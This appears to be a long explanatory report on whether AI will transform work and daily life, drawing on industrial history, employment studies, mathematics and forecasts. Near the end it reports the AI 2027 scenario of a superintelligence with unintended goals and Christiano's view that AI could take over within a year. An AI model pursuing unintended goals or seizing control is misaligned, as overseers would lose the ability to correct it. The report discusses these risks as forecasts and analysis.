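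Household machines did not create much leisure either. Economist Writing Every Day's *Women Have Always Worked More Than Men* reports that women's housework fell by almost 22 hours a week, but their total work, paid and unpaid, fell by only about four. Men took on more of the housework. People gained about four hours of leisure a week. Those aged 25 to 54 had gained five by 1980 but lost them by 2005. Lifetime leisure rose by almost half, nearly all of it because people lived longer.

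Altman's prediction that people would go on spending their time much as before therefore has a good precedent. But despite this stability, what people were doing changed a lot. In 1900, 13% of American children aged 10 to 13 had jobs. A girl of 13 who would once have worked in a mill now went to school, and her mother worked in an office instead of washing clothes by hand, but both were still busy for most of the week.

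The precedent also depended on rising wages. When wages rise, people can afford to work less, but they give up more pay for each hour off. As Ramey and Francis explain, leisure stays constant only if these two effects cancel out. AI could upset this balance. If people's wages fell while government payments or investment income made them richer overall, they could afford more time off and would lose less pay by taking it. Both effects would then favour less work, and Keynes's prediction of shorter working hours might come true later than he expected.

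Personal life changed more than the survival of the family suggests. Losing a child was once common and is now rare, and many parents would consider this change more important than anything that happened to factories. It was plainly a change for the better, as was the spread of the vote, so life can become hard to recognise because it has improved.

An article in Prospect says that neither electricity nor the internet required a thorough overhaul of laws, economies and politics. This is reasonable for the internet but more doubtful for electricity, given the labour laws that Narayanan mentions. It would be plainly false of the Industrial Revolution, which defines the threshold for transformative AI. Gradual change on that scale has happened once, and few of the institutions that people lived by in 1760 survived it in the same form.

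### The same change at different speeds

The decline of farming was one of the largest changes in the history of work, but it took a century in the United States. Some of it was brutal, as when drought and debt drove families off the Great Plains in the 1930s, but much of it happened because farmers' children chose other jobs.

Suppose an occupation has 100,000 workers with 40-year careers, spread evenly by age, so that 2,500 retire each year. It then has to shrink to 25,000 workers, and nobody new joins:

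| Time taken | Workers who retire | Workers who must leave mid-career |
|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 75,000 | 0 |
| 10 years | 25,000 | 50,000 |
| 3 years | 7,500 | 67,500 |

All three rows end with the same number of jobs, but the share of the workforce that has to lose a job ranges from none in the first row to two-thirds in the last.

Mechanical spinning at first gave Britain's handloom weavers more yarn and plenty of work, and by the 1820s around 240,000 of them worked in the cotton industry. Power looms then took over, and fewer than 50,000 weavers remained by 1850. Their pay had collapsed well before then. Mechanisation destroyed a large trade within about one working life, even though national output grew gradually throughout, at about 2% a year.

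Some workers resisted new machines. The Luddites, textile workers in the English Midlands and North, began breaking machines in 1811. Many had tried legal methods first. Wool finishers, for example, had petitioned Parliament to enforce old laws against machinery, but Parliament repealed those laws in 1809. The government sent about 12,000 soldiers against the Luddites, made breaking stocking frames a capital crime, and hanged 17 men at York in January 1813. The Luddites delayed the use of some machines locally but did not stop it. Hardly any of them could vote, which is a reason to expect resistance to work better in a modern democracy. Their descendants became much richer than they were, but those gains came too late to help workers who lost their trades in middle age.

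Modern economies also adjust slowly, as the growth of Chinese imports showed after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. The economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson compared American districts whose factories made the same goods as China, such as furniture and clothing, with other districts. To separate Chinese competition from other causes, they used the rise in Chinese exports to other rich countries. Their 2016 review, *The China Shock*, found that wages and employment in the affected districts stayed low for at least a decade, although standard theory predicted that workers would move to other industries or places. A later paper found that the damage persisted in 2019, though the surge in imports had levelled off around 2010.

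A related study by Daron Acemoglu and colleagues put the American jobs lost between 1999 and 2011 at 2 to 2.4 million, or under 2% of all jobs, spread over 12 years. Other economists think growth in services elsewhere made up for much of the national loss, and everyone who bought cheaper furniture gained a little. These gains did little for the districts that lost their factories, where Autor, Dorn and Hanson also found fewer marriages, more children in poor single-parent households and more early deaths among young men. The economy therefore affects personal life more than Altman's essays imply, at least where work disappears faster than people can replace it.

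AI might affect different places more evenly, since every city has accountants and lawyers. No single town would then lose most of its employers at once. But people who lost their jobs would have fewer unaffected places to move to.

### The case that AI will take decades

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are the best-known defenders of the view that AI will follow the pattern of electricity. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they predict that AI's transformative effects will take decades. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, and in a July 2026 talk Narayanan put AI on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. He expects future jobs to be "radically different", with people spending more of their working hours directing and checking AI, much as a crane operator controls a machine that does the lifting.

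Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a discovery to its effects into four stages. Researchers improve the underlying models. Companies turn the models into products, such as coding agents. Individuals learn to use the products well. Finally, organisations, professions and laws change to take advantage of them. Narayanan thinks this last stage takes decades and has hardly started even in software, where AI spread early. He speculates, for example, that if agents could write reliable programs of ten million lines, every firm might make its own software and software companies might disappear. If so, a gradual process could still end in large changes.

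Better models do not necessarily shorten the last stage. Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of a software engineer's work, and that the rest is deciding what to build and taking responsibility for it. If coding took no time, an engineer could finish 1.5 times as much. Jones reasons the same way about weak links. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor give a more extreme example: air traffic control still uses mid-twentieth-century technology despite the enormous cost of not replacing it.

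Narayanan also uses the history of bank tellers. Cash machines made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, and the number of tellers grew. But in the United States their number has fallen sharply since the late 2000s, as customers have switched to banking on their phones. The example therefore also fits Korinek and Suh's model, in which automation helps workers until it reaches their remaining tasks.

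Narayanan and Kapoor have changed or narrowed their position several times. In the guide, published in September 2025, they said they had been wrong to attribute the sense that AI adoption is unusually fast to a cognitive bias. They now think it has a real cause. People in the 1990s had years to get used to the internet while computers became cheaper, whereas an AI company can offer a new ability to hundreds of millions of people at once, and each of them has to decide whether to use it. They still thought this made actual adoption only slightly faster, because people and organisations take as long as ever to change their habits.

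Two months later, the joint statement *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Asterisk, 2025) set out where the two sides agreed. *AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. Both sides agree that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI", which can do virtually everything that top humans can, faster and more cheaply. They also agree that if companies built and deployed it within a decade, the normal-technology view would have failed. Narayanan and Kapoor thought this unlikely, and expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years.

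In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) used their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, to reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had accepted their argument about jobs but rejected their argument about dangerous uses. They say the two arguments have different foundations. In their view, adoption is slow because firms have to reorganise, and this protects jobs, but an attacker can use a new ability without reorganising anything. Their argument about misuse depends instead on whether society builds good enough defences.

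By July, Narayanan was saying the framework would hold "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for instance through recursive self-improvement. In the 2025 guide, he and Kapoor had said it would hold even if AI improved itself, though they conceded in a footnote that self-improvement would make them more likely to be wrong. Narayanan still argues that nothing a company achieves in its laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. Medical treatments, for example, would still need clinical trials, which can take 10 to 15 years.

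Their predictions about AI's abilities have held up less well than those about adoption. The joint statement predicted that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, but in 2026 Patel already described GPT-6 as able to solve Millennium Prize problems. Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly reply that they expected slow effects even with rapid progress in capability, so a laboratory breakthrough does not count against them. This also means that the evidence most people follow can hardly confirm or refute their main claim, and a clear test may come only when firms have had time to reorganise.

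### A century of change in ten years

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, both at the research organisation Forethought, use history to argue the opposite. They ask readers to imagine that everything people discovered and invented between 1925 and 2025 had arrived in the ten years after 1925. The first nonstop flight across the Pacific would have taken place in late 1925 and the Moon landing in mid-1929. The Second World War would have lasted about seven months, and 30 new countries would have written constitutions within a year.

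MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI could cause an acceleration like this. Worldwide research effort grows by less than 5% a year, because it depends on training more people. They estimate that the total cognitive work done by AI is growing more than 500 times as fast as the total done by humans. Once AI contributes about as much as humans do, total research effort would start to grow at closer to AI's rate. They conclude that AI is likely to bring a century's worth of technological progress in under a decade. They expect mathematics and computer science to speed up most, and fields that need slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development, to speed up least.

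If events sped up tenfold, people would not think, learn or negotiate ten times as fast, so history could take a different course. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to living through the last century while awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. At ten times the speed, the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the talks, wrote that a decision within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

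Institutions also have fixed schedules. The American drug regulator held its key meeting on the first COVID-19 vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, and MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest this may have been partly because of a rule requiring at least 15 days' public notice. If technology advanced ten times as fast as before, a four-year presidential term would include what used to be 40 years' worth of new technology. A child who started school at five and left at 18 would see 130 years' worth, and the teachers would have trained before most of it existed.

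The vaccine is also evidence that institutions can move quickly. Regulators authorised it within a year of scientists publishing the virus's genome, whereas most earlier vaccines had taken many years. They could do this because governments gave one problem priority over almost everything else. An accelerated decade would bring many urgent problems at once, and governments could not give them all that priority.

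### Where the comparisons fail

In their thought experiment about 1925, MacAskill and Moorhouse list decolonisation, feminism and human rights alongside inventions such as jet aircraft and antibiotics. Those social changes depended on millions of people changing their minds, which MacAskill and Moorhouse say is hard to speed up. Some technologies also need slow construction before they affect many people. Jet aircraft would not have changed many lives in 1930 without airports, trained pilots and passengers who could afford tickets. AI could therefore produce a century's worth of designs in a decade while most of them waited for people to build and use them. In that case, MacAskill and Moorhouse could be right about the speed of research, and Narayanan and Kapoor could be right that most workplaces would change more slowly.

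The delay would be shortest where few people have to agree. Thousands of factory owners had to rebuild to make use of electricity, but only one government had to decide to build the atomic bomb, and the United States used it less than seven years after scientists discovered nuclear fission. A technology with a single determined buyer can skip most of the stages that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. Armies, police forces and AI companies are such buyers, so human control could change sooner than employment or daily routine.

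Electricity is an imperfect precedent for a different reason. Engineers and managers spent much of the 40 years learning to redesign factories, and electricity could not help them do it. AI could do some of that work by studying how a firm operates and proposing a better arrangement. Entrepreneurs could also start new firms around AI, just as growing industries built electric plants while older ones kept their steam engines. These differences are a reason to expect AI adoption to take less than 40 years, but they give little reason to expect it within two, because firms would still need customers' trust and changes in the law.

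Earlier machines also left other work for people to do. Farmers' children could become clerks because no machine could do a clerk's job. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, observes that people moved to mental work when machines replaced muscle power, and asks what work would remain if machines replaced brain power too. Narayanan's answer is that people will control the machines. This may keep many people employed for as long as they can do it better than AI can.

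Another post, *AI is not normal technology*, accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035, but argues that AI might change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology, even if employment changes slowly. The history of work cannot settle that question, because earlier machines such as looms and dynamos could not hold conversations or give advice.

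Makrehchi finds it reassuring that no earlier transition was a true singularity. Even after the printing press, the steam engine and nuclear weapons, societies eventually developed rules and institutions that could cope. He suggests judging AI by whether labour markets, schools and laws adapt within years or are overwhelmed within months. But adaptation can take decades. Britain did not appoint factory inspectors until 1833, 62 years after Arkwright opened his mill at Cromford. The inspectors could still be useful because the factories they visited were recognisably the same kind of place as Arkwright's mill.

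Everyday life stayed recognisable through earlier technological transitions because people had to think of every improvement. A power loom could put a weaver out of work, but it could not design a better loom. Industrial change could therefore go only as fast as people could invent, persuade and build, which helped those trying to govern it keep up. If inventors and investors had lost interest, the machines would have stayed as they were. AI that does AI research could remove this limit. Improvement would then continue unless somebody decided to stop it, and that person would need enough time to understand what was happening and the power to enforce the decision.

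## What AI has changed in daily life and institutions so far

By late 2026 more than a billion people used AI every week, yet most statistics on leisure, output and total employment had hardly changed. OpenAI's 2025 forecast that daily life would feel "surprisingly constant" fits most people's experience so far. It fits poorly for people in their early twenties, who have found it harder to get office jobs in several countries, though AI may be only part of the reason, and for mathematicians, whose profession has changed within months.

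### A billion users and an ordinary day

OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026), about one person in seven worldwide. ChatGPT had 100 million in 2023 and more than 800 million by October 2025, according to Tech.eu's *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman*. Use at work has also grown quickly in Canada, where the share of workers who used generative AI, which produces text or images, rose from 17% in September 2024 to 30% in July 2025, according to Statistics Canada's *Workplace artificial intelligence use* (2026). Canadian HR Reporter's *How many Canadian workers are using GenAI?* puts the share at 35.9% for the year to March 2026, and at nearly two-thirds in professional, scientific and technical services.

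These figures count people who use AI at all, and most of them use it lightly. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) found that 700 million weekly users were sending about 18 billion messages a week in July 2025, an average of fewer than four a day each. Nearly three-quarters of the messages had nothing to do with work. Most messages asked for practical advice, information or help with writing, which people used to get from search engines, books and friends.

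Diaries of how people spend their time also show no sharp change. For the American Time Use Survey, the Bureau of Labor Statistics asks thousands of people to account for a whole day. Americans watched television for an average of 2.8 hours a day in 2022 and 2.6 hours in 2024, and it remained by far their largest leisure activity. But the diaries don't record which tools people use, so someone who once spent an hour writing a report and now spends an hour correcting an AI's draft is counted as working in both cases. The survey can show whether adults still spend much of the week at work, but it reveals little about whether the work itself has changed.

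Personal life is most likely to change early through AI companionship. Common Sense Media, an American charity that studies children's use of media, surveyed 1,060 teenagers for *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025). It found that 72% had tried an AI companion and 52% used one at least a few times a month. A third of users had discussed something serious with an AI instead of a person, but 80% of them still spent more time with their real friends than with AI.

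Chatterji and colleagues found much less of this on ChatGPT, where only 1.9% of messages were about relationships or personal reflection, though that is still about 340 million of the 18 billion messages sent each week. The two results are compatible because many teenagers use apps made for companionship, and a person can confide in a machine once without doing so regularly.

It is unclear whether these conversations replace human company. Researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI followed 981 people who used a chatbot for four weeks (*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Those who used it most were lonelier at the end and spent less time with other people. The researchers randomly assigned each person a kind of chatbot, but people chose how long to talk to it, so heavy use may have made some people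 lonely, or lonely people may have used it more.

### Fewer openings for young workers

The most detailed evidence on employment comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed the same firms, which employed between 3.5 and 5 million people, every month from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by exposure to AI, meaning how many of their tasks a language model could help with or take over, and divided them into five equal groups.

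They found no sign of widespread job losses. Employment at these firms rose by about 6% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, and by about 4% even in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young workers in the exposed jobs at the start, there were 89 at the end, 19% fewer than the 110 there would have been if those jobs had kept pace with the rest.

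About half of the 19% gap comes from growth in other occupations. The rest comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, since workers in exposed jobs did not become more likely to leave. The figure therefore does not mean that a fifth of young office workers lost their jobs. Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 2%.

AI is a plausible cause of the fall in employment among young workers for two reasons. First, employment grew by about 10% among workers aged 35 to 49 in the same AI-exposed occupations, although they faced the same rise in interest rates. Second, the losses among young workers came in occupations where people use Anthropic's Claude mostly to do tasks for them, while young workers' employment held steady or grew where people use it mostly to help with their own work.

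But other explanations are possible. Exposed jobs are mostly graduate jobs, and the market for graduates may have weakened for reasons unrelated to AI. The gap in young workers' employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations is about 18 percentage points. It falls to 9 points when Brynjolfsson and colleagues allow for the share of graduates in each occupation, and to 8, which could be chance, when they also allow for interest rates and working from home. Adjusting for graduates may remove part of AI's effect, since AI may affect young people because it is good at what universities teach. The researchers also note that the two groups of occupations had diverged earlier, during the pandemic, and that the gap is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's records. They call their results descriptive and do not claim that AI caused them.

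Economists working with the Banque de France and the business school HEC Paris found a similar pattern in official French data on permanent contracts signed and ended between January 2019 and March 2026. They used a language model to rate how far AI could perform the tasks in more than 1,500 occupations, allowing for how much each needed physical presence or human contact. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* reports that permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28% in the most exposed occupations and by 7.5% in the least exposed. Employers in the most exposed occupations now make about 75,000 fewer permanent hires in this age group each year than before ChatGPT's release. Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026) adds that the gap between more and less exposed occupations is smaller among older workers.

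Hiring can fall this far without much effect on the number of people in work, because fewer people are also leaving. Permanent contracts held by young people ended 23% less often in the most exposed occupations. If employers in those occupations used to take on 100 young people a year and lose 100, they would now take on 72 and lose 77. Young people looking for work would find 28 fewer openings, while the number of young people employed would fall by only five. In *Generative AI*, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues also found no significant difference in total employment between firms that used AI intensively and the rest.

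Canadian studies offer little evidence that AI has reduced employment or youth hiring. In *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, Mehdi and Frenette (2026) grouped jobs by exposure to AI and by whether AI was likely to help or replace the worker. Employment generally grew in every group between November 2022 and December 2025. MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* reports on a later Statistics Canada study of hiring, from November 2026. According to Head Topics' account of the same study, youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI.

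| Researchers | What they compared | Young workers | Total employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues (United States) | Numbers employed, by occupation and age | 19% short in exposed jobs | Up 6% |
| Bergeaud and colleagues (France) | Permanent hires and exits by occupation; employment by firm | Hires down 28% in the most exposed jobs, 7.5% in the least | No clear difference between heavy users of AI and other firms |
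| Mehdi and Frenette (Canada) | Numbers employed, by exposure and likely effect of AI | Generally weaker growth at ages 15 to 29 than at 30 to 49 | Up, whatever the exposure |

Some of the disagreement comes from whom the researchers count as young. Statistics Canada's youngest group includes teenagers, who often work in shops and restaurants, where language models can do little. Canadian teenagers have also had a particularly bad few years. Royer and Tapp (2026) report in *The Weakest Link* that teenage unemployment was above 20% by mid-2026, and they attribute part of the problem to a slowing economy. A slump that cuts hiring everywhere makes it harder to detect any extra fall in jobs exposed to AI. ADP's records of American firms also contain a higher share of large employers and exposed occupations than the national average.

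The Bank of Canada found that unemployed people in Canada whose occupations were highly exposed to AI had become less likely to find work than those in other occupations, though workers in both groups lost or left their jobs at similar rates. The American and French data show the same pattern. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports that other researchers have found fewer hires of exposed young workers in the United States and Britain. In Sweden, Örebro University's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people* (2026) describes employment shifting from younger to older workers in AI-related fields, but attributes most of the overall fall in job advertisements to a weak economy.

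Employers in several countries have probably become less willing to hire beginners for work that AI can do, but it is quite uncertain how much of this AI has caused. These studies cannot settle the question because they compare occupations and firms that also differ in other ways. They also cannot separate the effect of AI itself from the effect of managers' expectations, since a firm may stop hiring junior analysts because it thinks AI will soon do the work. Comparing exposed and unexposed jobs can also miss knock-on effects. If a graduate who cannot find an office job works in a café instead, a teenager may lose the chance of that job even though AI cannot do it.

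### Output and productivity

AI has affected American output more through the building of data centres than through their use. Insee (2026), the French statistics office, calculated that business investment in digital services and infrastructure accounted for a third of American growth in 2025, or roughly 0.7 percentage points out of about 2%. Not all of this investment was for AI, and some went on imported equipment. Output per hour grew by between 2% and 3% a year in 2024 and 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which is faster than in the 2010s but no faster than around 2000. Christiano's slow takeoff would require the whole economy to grow about nine times as fast as it did in 2025.

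French firms also report wide use and modest results. In a Banque de France survey of some 7,000 firms in early 2026, 67% of firms with at least 20 employees used generative AI (Genre and Parpais, 2026). Only 31% of the users had seen any gain in productivity, and 38% of firms said their main obstacle to using AI more was a lack of uses for it. Firms expected larger gains over the next three years, along with a moderate loss of jobs. In Canada, almost 90% of the firms that adopted AI reported no change in employment, according to Statistics Canada figures cited in Signal49 Research's *AI on the Horizon*.

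Use on this scale hardly shows in national statistics because it would add little to output each year. *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) reports a November 2024 survey in which American workers who used generative AI said it saved them 5.4% of their working hours. If 36% of workers saved that much time and spent all of it on extra work, output would see a one-time rise of about 1.9%. Spread over three years, this is about 0.6% a year, which economists could easily mistake for an ordinary fluctuation. The gain would be smaller if people took some of the time as longer breaks. It could be much larger if firms reorganised around AI, as factory owners eventually did around electric motors.

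### Mathematics in the autumn of 2026

AI changed mathematical research far more quickly. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts, written by an unreleased model, that solved or made progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. According to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*, the model had attempted about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt. It therefore solved or made progress on about 9% of them. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, is "math's most famous problem", according to Understanding AI's report on the proof.

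Alpöge wrote the proof in 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The mathematicians who maintain Lean certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Reading it at one line a second for eight hours a day would take about 590 days, so mathematicians could be sure that the hypothesis was true well before anyone had read the whole proof. Five days later there was a version of 76,000 lines, which would take under three days to read at the same pace, though far longer to understand.

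This separation of proof from understanding was already worrying many leading mathematicians. On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao and colleagues, 2026). They accepted that AI could now solve major problems, but argued that companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark. They saw a solution as only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. People who spent years on a hard problem usually had to invent ideas that others could use elsewhere, so their solution was good evidence of new understanding, whereas a machine's solution may not be.

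A defender of the companies could answer that certainty is valuable too. Mathematicians have proved many theorems by assuming the Riemann hypothesis, and those theorems no longer depend on a guess. People can also study a machine's proof for ideas, perhaps with AI to explain them. This is a good reply about any one problem, but it does less to answer the worry about how young mathematicians will learn to have their own ideas if machines solve the problems they would have practised on.

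Mathematicians are also arguing about credit. By late November, about half of new mathematics papers disclosed some contribution from AI, according to *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (Quanta Magazine, November 2026). Thousands of mathematicians have signed the Leiden Declaration, which reserves credit for humans. OpenAI signs papers as a company, and Anthropic lists Claude as the author.

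Universities choose whom to hire and promote largely by reading lists of publications. If a candidate's best paper owes most of its ideas to a model, a hiring committee can no longer judge the candidate's ability from the list as it used to. An author also has to answer for mistakes. OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts the day after posting them because of a sign error. Only about 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer could check, according to the Xena Project, a group that promotes the proof-checking language Lean.

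Employment statistics may take years to reflect AI's effect on mathematicians' work, because many mathematicians have permanent posts and universities also need them to teach. A mathematics department could keep the same staff and timetable while its members spent their days choosing questions for AI and trying to understand the answers.

Mathematics is a poor guide to how fast AI will change other fields, because a computer can check a proof and a new theorem needs no customers, safety trials or rebuilt factories. Mathematics can therefore skip most of the stages that Narayanan and Kapoor expect to take decades. It does show how quickly AI can change an established profession when few steps separate a laboratory's result from its use.

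### University coursework

Universities changed almost as fast, although they look much the same from the outside. Freeman (2025) surveyed 1,041 British undergraduates for the Higher Education Policy Institute's *Student Generative AI Survey 2025*. The share who had used generative AI for assessed work rose from 53% to 88% in one year. About 18% had put AI-generated text directly into work they handed in.

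Markers find AI-written text hard to spot. Researchers at the University of Reading submitted GPT-4's answers to take-home exams in five psychology modules under the names of 33 invented students, without telling the markers. In *A real-world test of artificial intelligence "infiltration" of a university examinations system* (2024), Scarfe and colleagues report that markers did not suspect 94% of these answers. The GPT-4 answers scored about half a grade higher on average than real students' work. The sample was small and came from one department, but the model was also far weaker than those available in 2026.

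An essay written at home has therefore lost much of its value as evidence of what a student can do. Universities can recover some of it with supervised or spoken exams, which are an older practice than coursework. Making sure that students still learn is harder. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand secondary-school students in Turkey. Those who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems correctly than students without one. When they later took an exam without it, they scored 17% worse than students who had never had it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm.

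Surveys of students and firms are much less informative about human control. A company counts towards the 67% of French firms that use AI whether its staff check every answer or none. A better measure would be how often people overrule the system. A fall in that number would still be hard to interpret, because the system might have improved or staff might have stopped checking its answers.

### Two explanations for the same calm

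Narayanan and Kapoor expect most workplaces to change slowly even when AI improves quickly, so they would predict a calm 2026. People who expect an abrupt change later would also predict this, because in Korinek and Suh's example wages collapse only late in the transition, and in Patel's account AI speeds up research before it changes most other work.

Evidence should shift opinion between two views only if one of them made it more likely than the other did. In symbols:

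new odds = old odds × P(calm | slow change) / P(calm | delayed break)

Suppose someone thinks slow change and a delayed break are equally likely. If a calm 2026 had a 95% chance under slow change and an 80% chance under a delayed break, the calm raises the odds of slow change from 1 to about 1.19, and its probability from 50% to 54%. The calm is much stronger evidence against the prediction of mass unemployment by now. If a calm 2026 had only a 10% chance under that prediction, the odds of the prediction relative to slow change fall by a factor of 9.5.

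The employment figures also lag behind advances in AI. The French hiring data end in March 2026 and the American payroll data in June, before the autumn's results in mathematics. Firms need time to try a new model, trust it and change their plans, so recent figures largely reflect decisions about older systems. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), from the French finance ministry's DG Trésor, concludes that researchers cannot yet determine AI's total effect on employment, because too little time has passed and firms still use AI only modestly.

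The employment shortfall among young American workers gives mild support to the view that change is slow. It reached 15% by July 2025, 32 months after ChatGPT's release, and 19% eleven months later. It grew by about 5.6 points a year in the first period and 4.4 in the second, which is fairly steady allowing for rounding, even though METR thinks AI progress sped up in the second period. If a sudden break is only delayed, the shortfall would eventually start growing much faster.

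A better test is what happens to experienced workers once AI can do their whole job unsupervised and for less than their wages. Until then, both views predict that firms will keep them, because someone has to do the rest of the job. After that, if organisations adapt as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor think, an occupation should shrink not much faster than its members retire. With 40-year careers, about 90% of the jobs would remain after four years. If a break is coming, perhaps half would be gone by then, and firms would be dismissing people in mid-career.

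To see this in time, researchers would have to track dismissals as well as hires, and include firms that open or close. ADP's sample contains only firms that existed throughout the period, so if a new company with ten employees and many AI agents drove an old one with 200 out of business, neither would appear in the sample. Translators would be a sensible group to watch first. The French researchers rank them among the workers most exposed to AI, and their records would show whether employers were ending experienced translators' contracts as well as hiring fewer beginners.

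## What forecasters and experts expect

People who study AI disagree by decades about when it will match human experts, and about what would follow. Some expect superintelligence soon after AI can do AI research. Many economists think growth and employment would stay within ranges the United States has seen before, even if AI surpassed people at most kinds of work.

### *AI 2027* and its revisions

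*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail how AI might become superintelligent by the end of 2027. According to a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, AI agents make a fictional company's research ten times as fast, and a superintelligence eventually emerges with goals its makers did not intend. The scenario has one ending in which developers keep racing and another in which they slow down.

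The authors thought AGI was more likely to arrive in 2027 than in any other single year, but their median estimates were somewhat later. Someone could give 2027 a 15% chance, more than any other year, and still think AGI will probably arrive after 2029.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable AI progress in 2025 was at about 65% of the pace AI 2027 had predicted, which they later revised to 75%. A discussion on the blog Second Thoughts points out that the 65% came mostly from benchmark scores and data-centre construction. AI was speeding up research by only 17% of the predicted amount.

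The forecasts then moved earlier. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so capable that an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) changed the dates little in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, but began to rely more on how much AI speeds up engineers. They had previously relied on METR's time horizons, although nobody knows how long a task an AI must be able to complete to count as an automated coder.

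The largest change came in November. Lifland and colleagues now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. A company would rather rely entirely on such AI than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, who had the earliest forecast in the group, gave this only a 50% chance of happening before 2029. The group also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

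Their main reason was METR's study of Anthropic. They calculate that the AI-driven acceleration it implies is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Nine months earlier, AI's contribution to research had been far behind the scenario.

They tried several ways of extending the recent trends:

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Their full model, adjusted to match METR's estimate for November | February 2027 |
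| Recent improvement in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI performs | Late 2027 |
| Staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because these methods rely heavily on METR's estimate and on data from Anthropic. If METR has overestimated the acceleration, several of the dates are too early. The dates all concern research ability inside an AI company, so they do not predict when other workplaces will change.

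### Why Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree

Patel (2026) interviewed Kokotajlo alongside Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Kokotajlo thinks there is a more than 50% chance that before 2029 an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert. Erdil puts the chance at about 20%, and his median estimate for full automation is 2040.

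The difference comes mostly from what they call a software-only singularity, an extreme case of the self-sustaining acceleration that Cunningham and colleagues model. The feedback loop would continue through many tenfold gains before stopping, even with a fixed number of chips and a roughly fixed amount of data from people, and would perhaps produce ten years of progress in six months. Erdil thinks the evidence supports only a 10–20% chance of this within three years. Kokotajlo expects AI's remaining weaknesses, such as needing far more data than a person to learn something, to disappear quickly once AI research is automated.

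Nobody has measured the loop well enough to settle this, but Kokotajlo's and Erdil's predictions for 2027 differ enough to test. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and control a robot to fold laundry at roughly human speed.

They agreed that their probabilities were not hugely different and that society needed a plan either way. Even by Erdil's estimate, a government would have a one-in-five chance of facing the most disruptive event in its history within about two years.

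Other well-known forecasters have moved towards earlier dates. Mowshowitz (2026) rounds up reactions to METR's study in *Quickly, There's No Time* and reports that Paul Christiano now expects very rapid progress very soon and thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. Christiano argued in 2018 that takeoff would be slow, but that argument did not imply it would come late.

### Larger panels expect AGI much later

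The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a fixed group of experts, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The panel began with 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists, according to *Introducing LEAP* (2025). The institute puts the same questions to 60 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions about world events, and to 1,400 members of the public.

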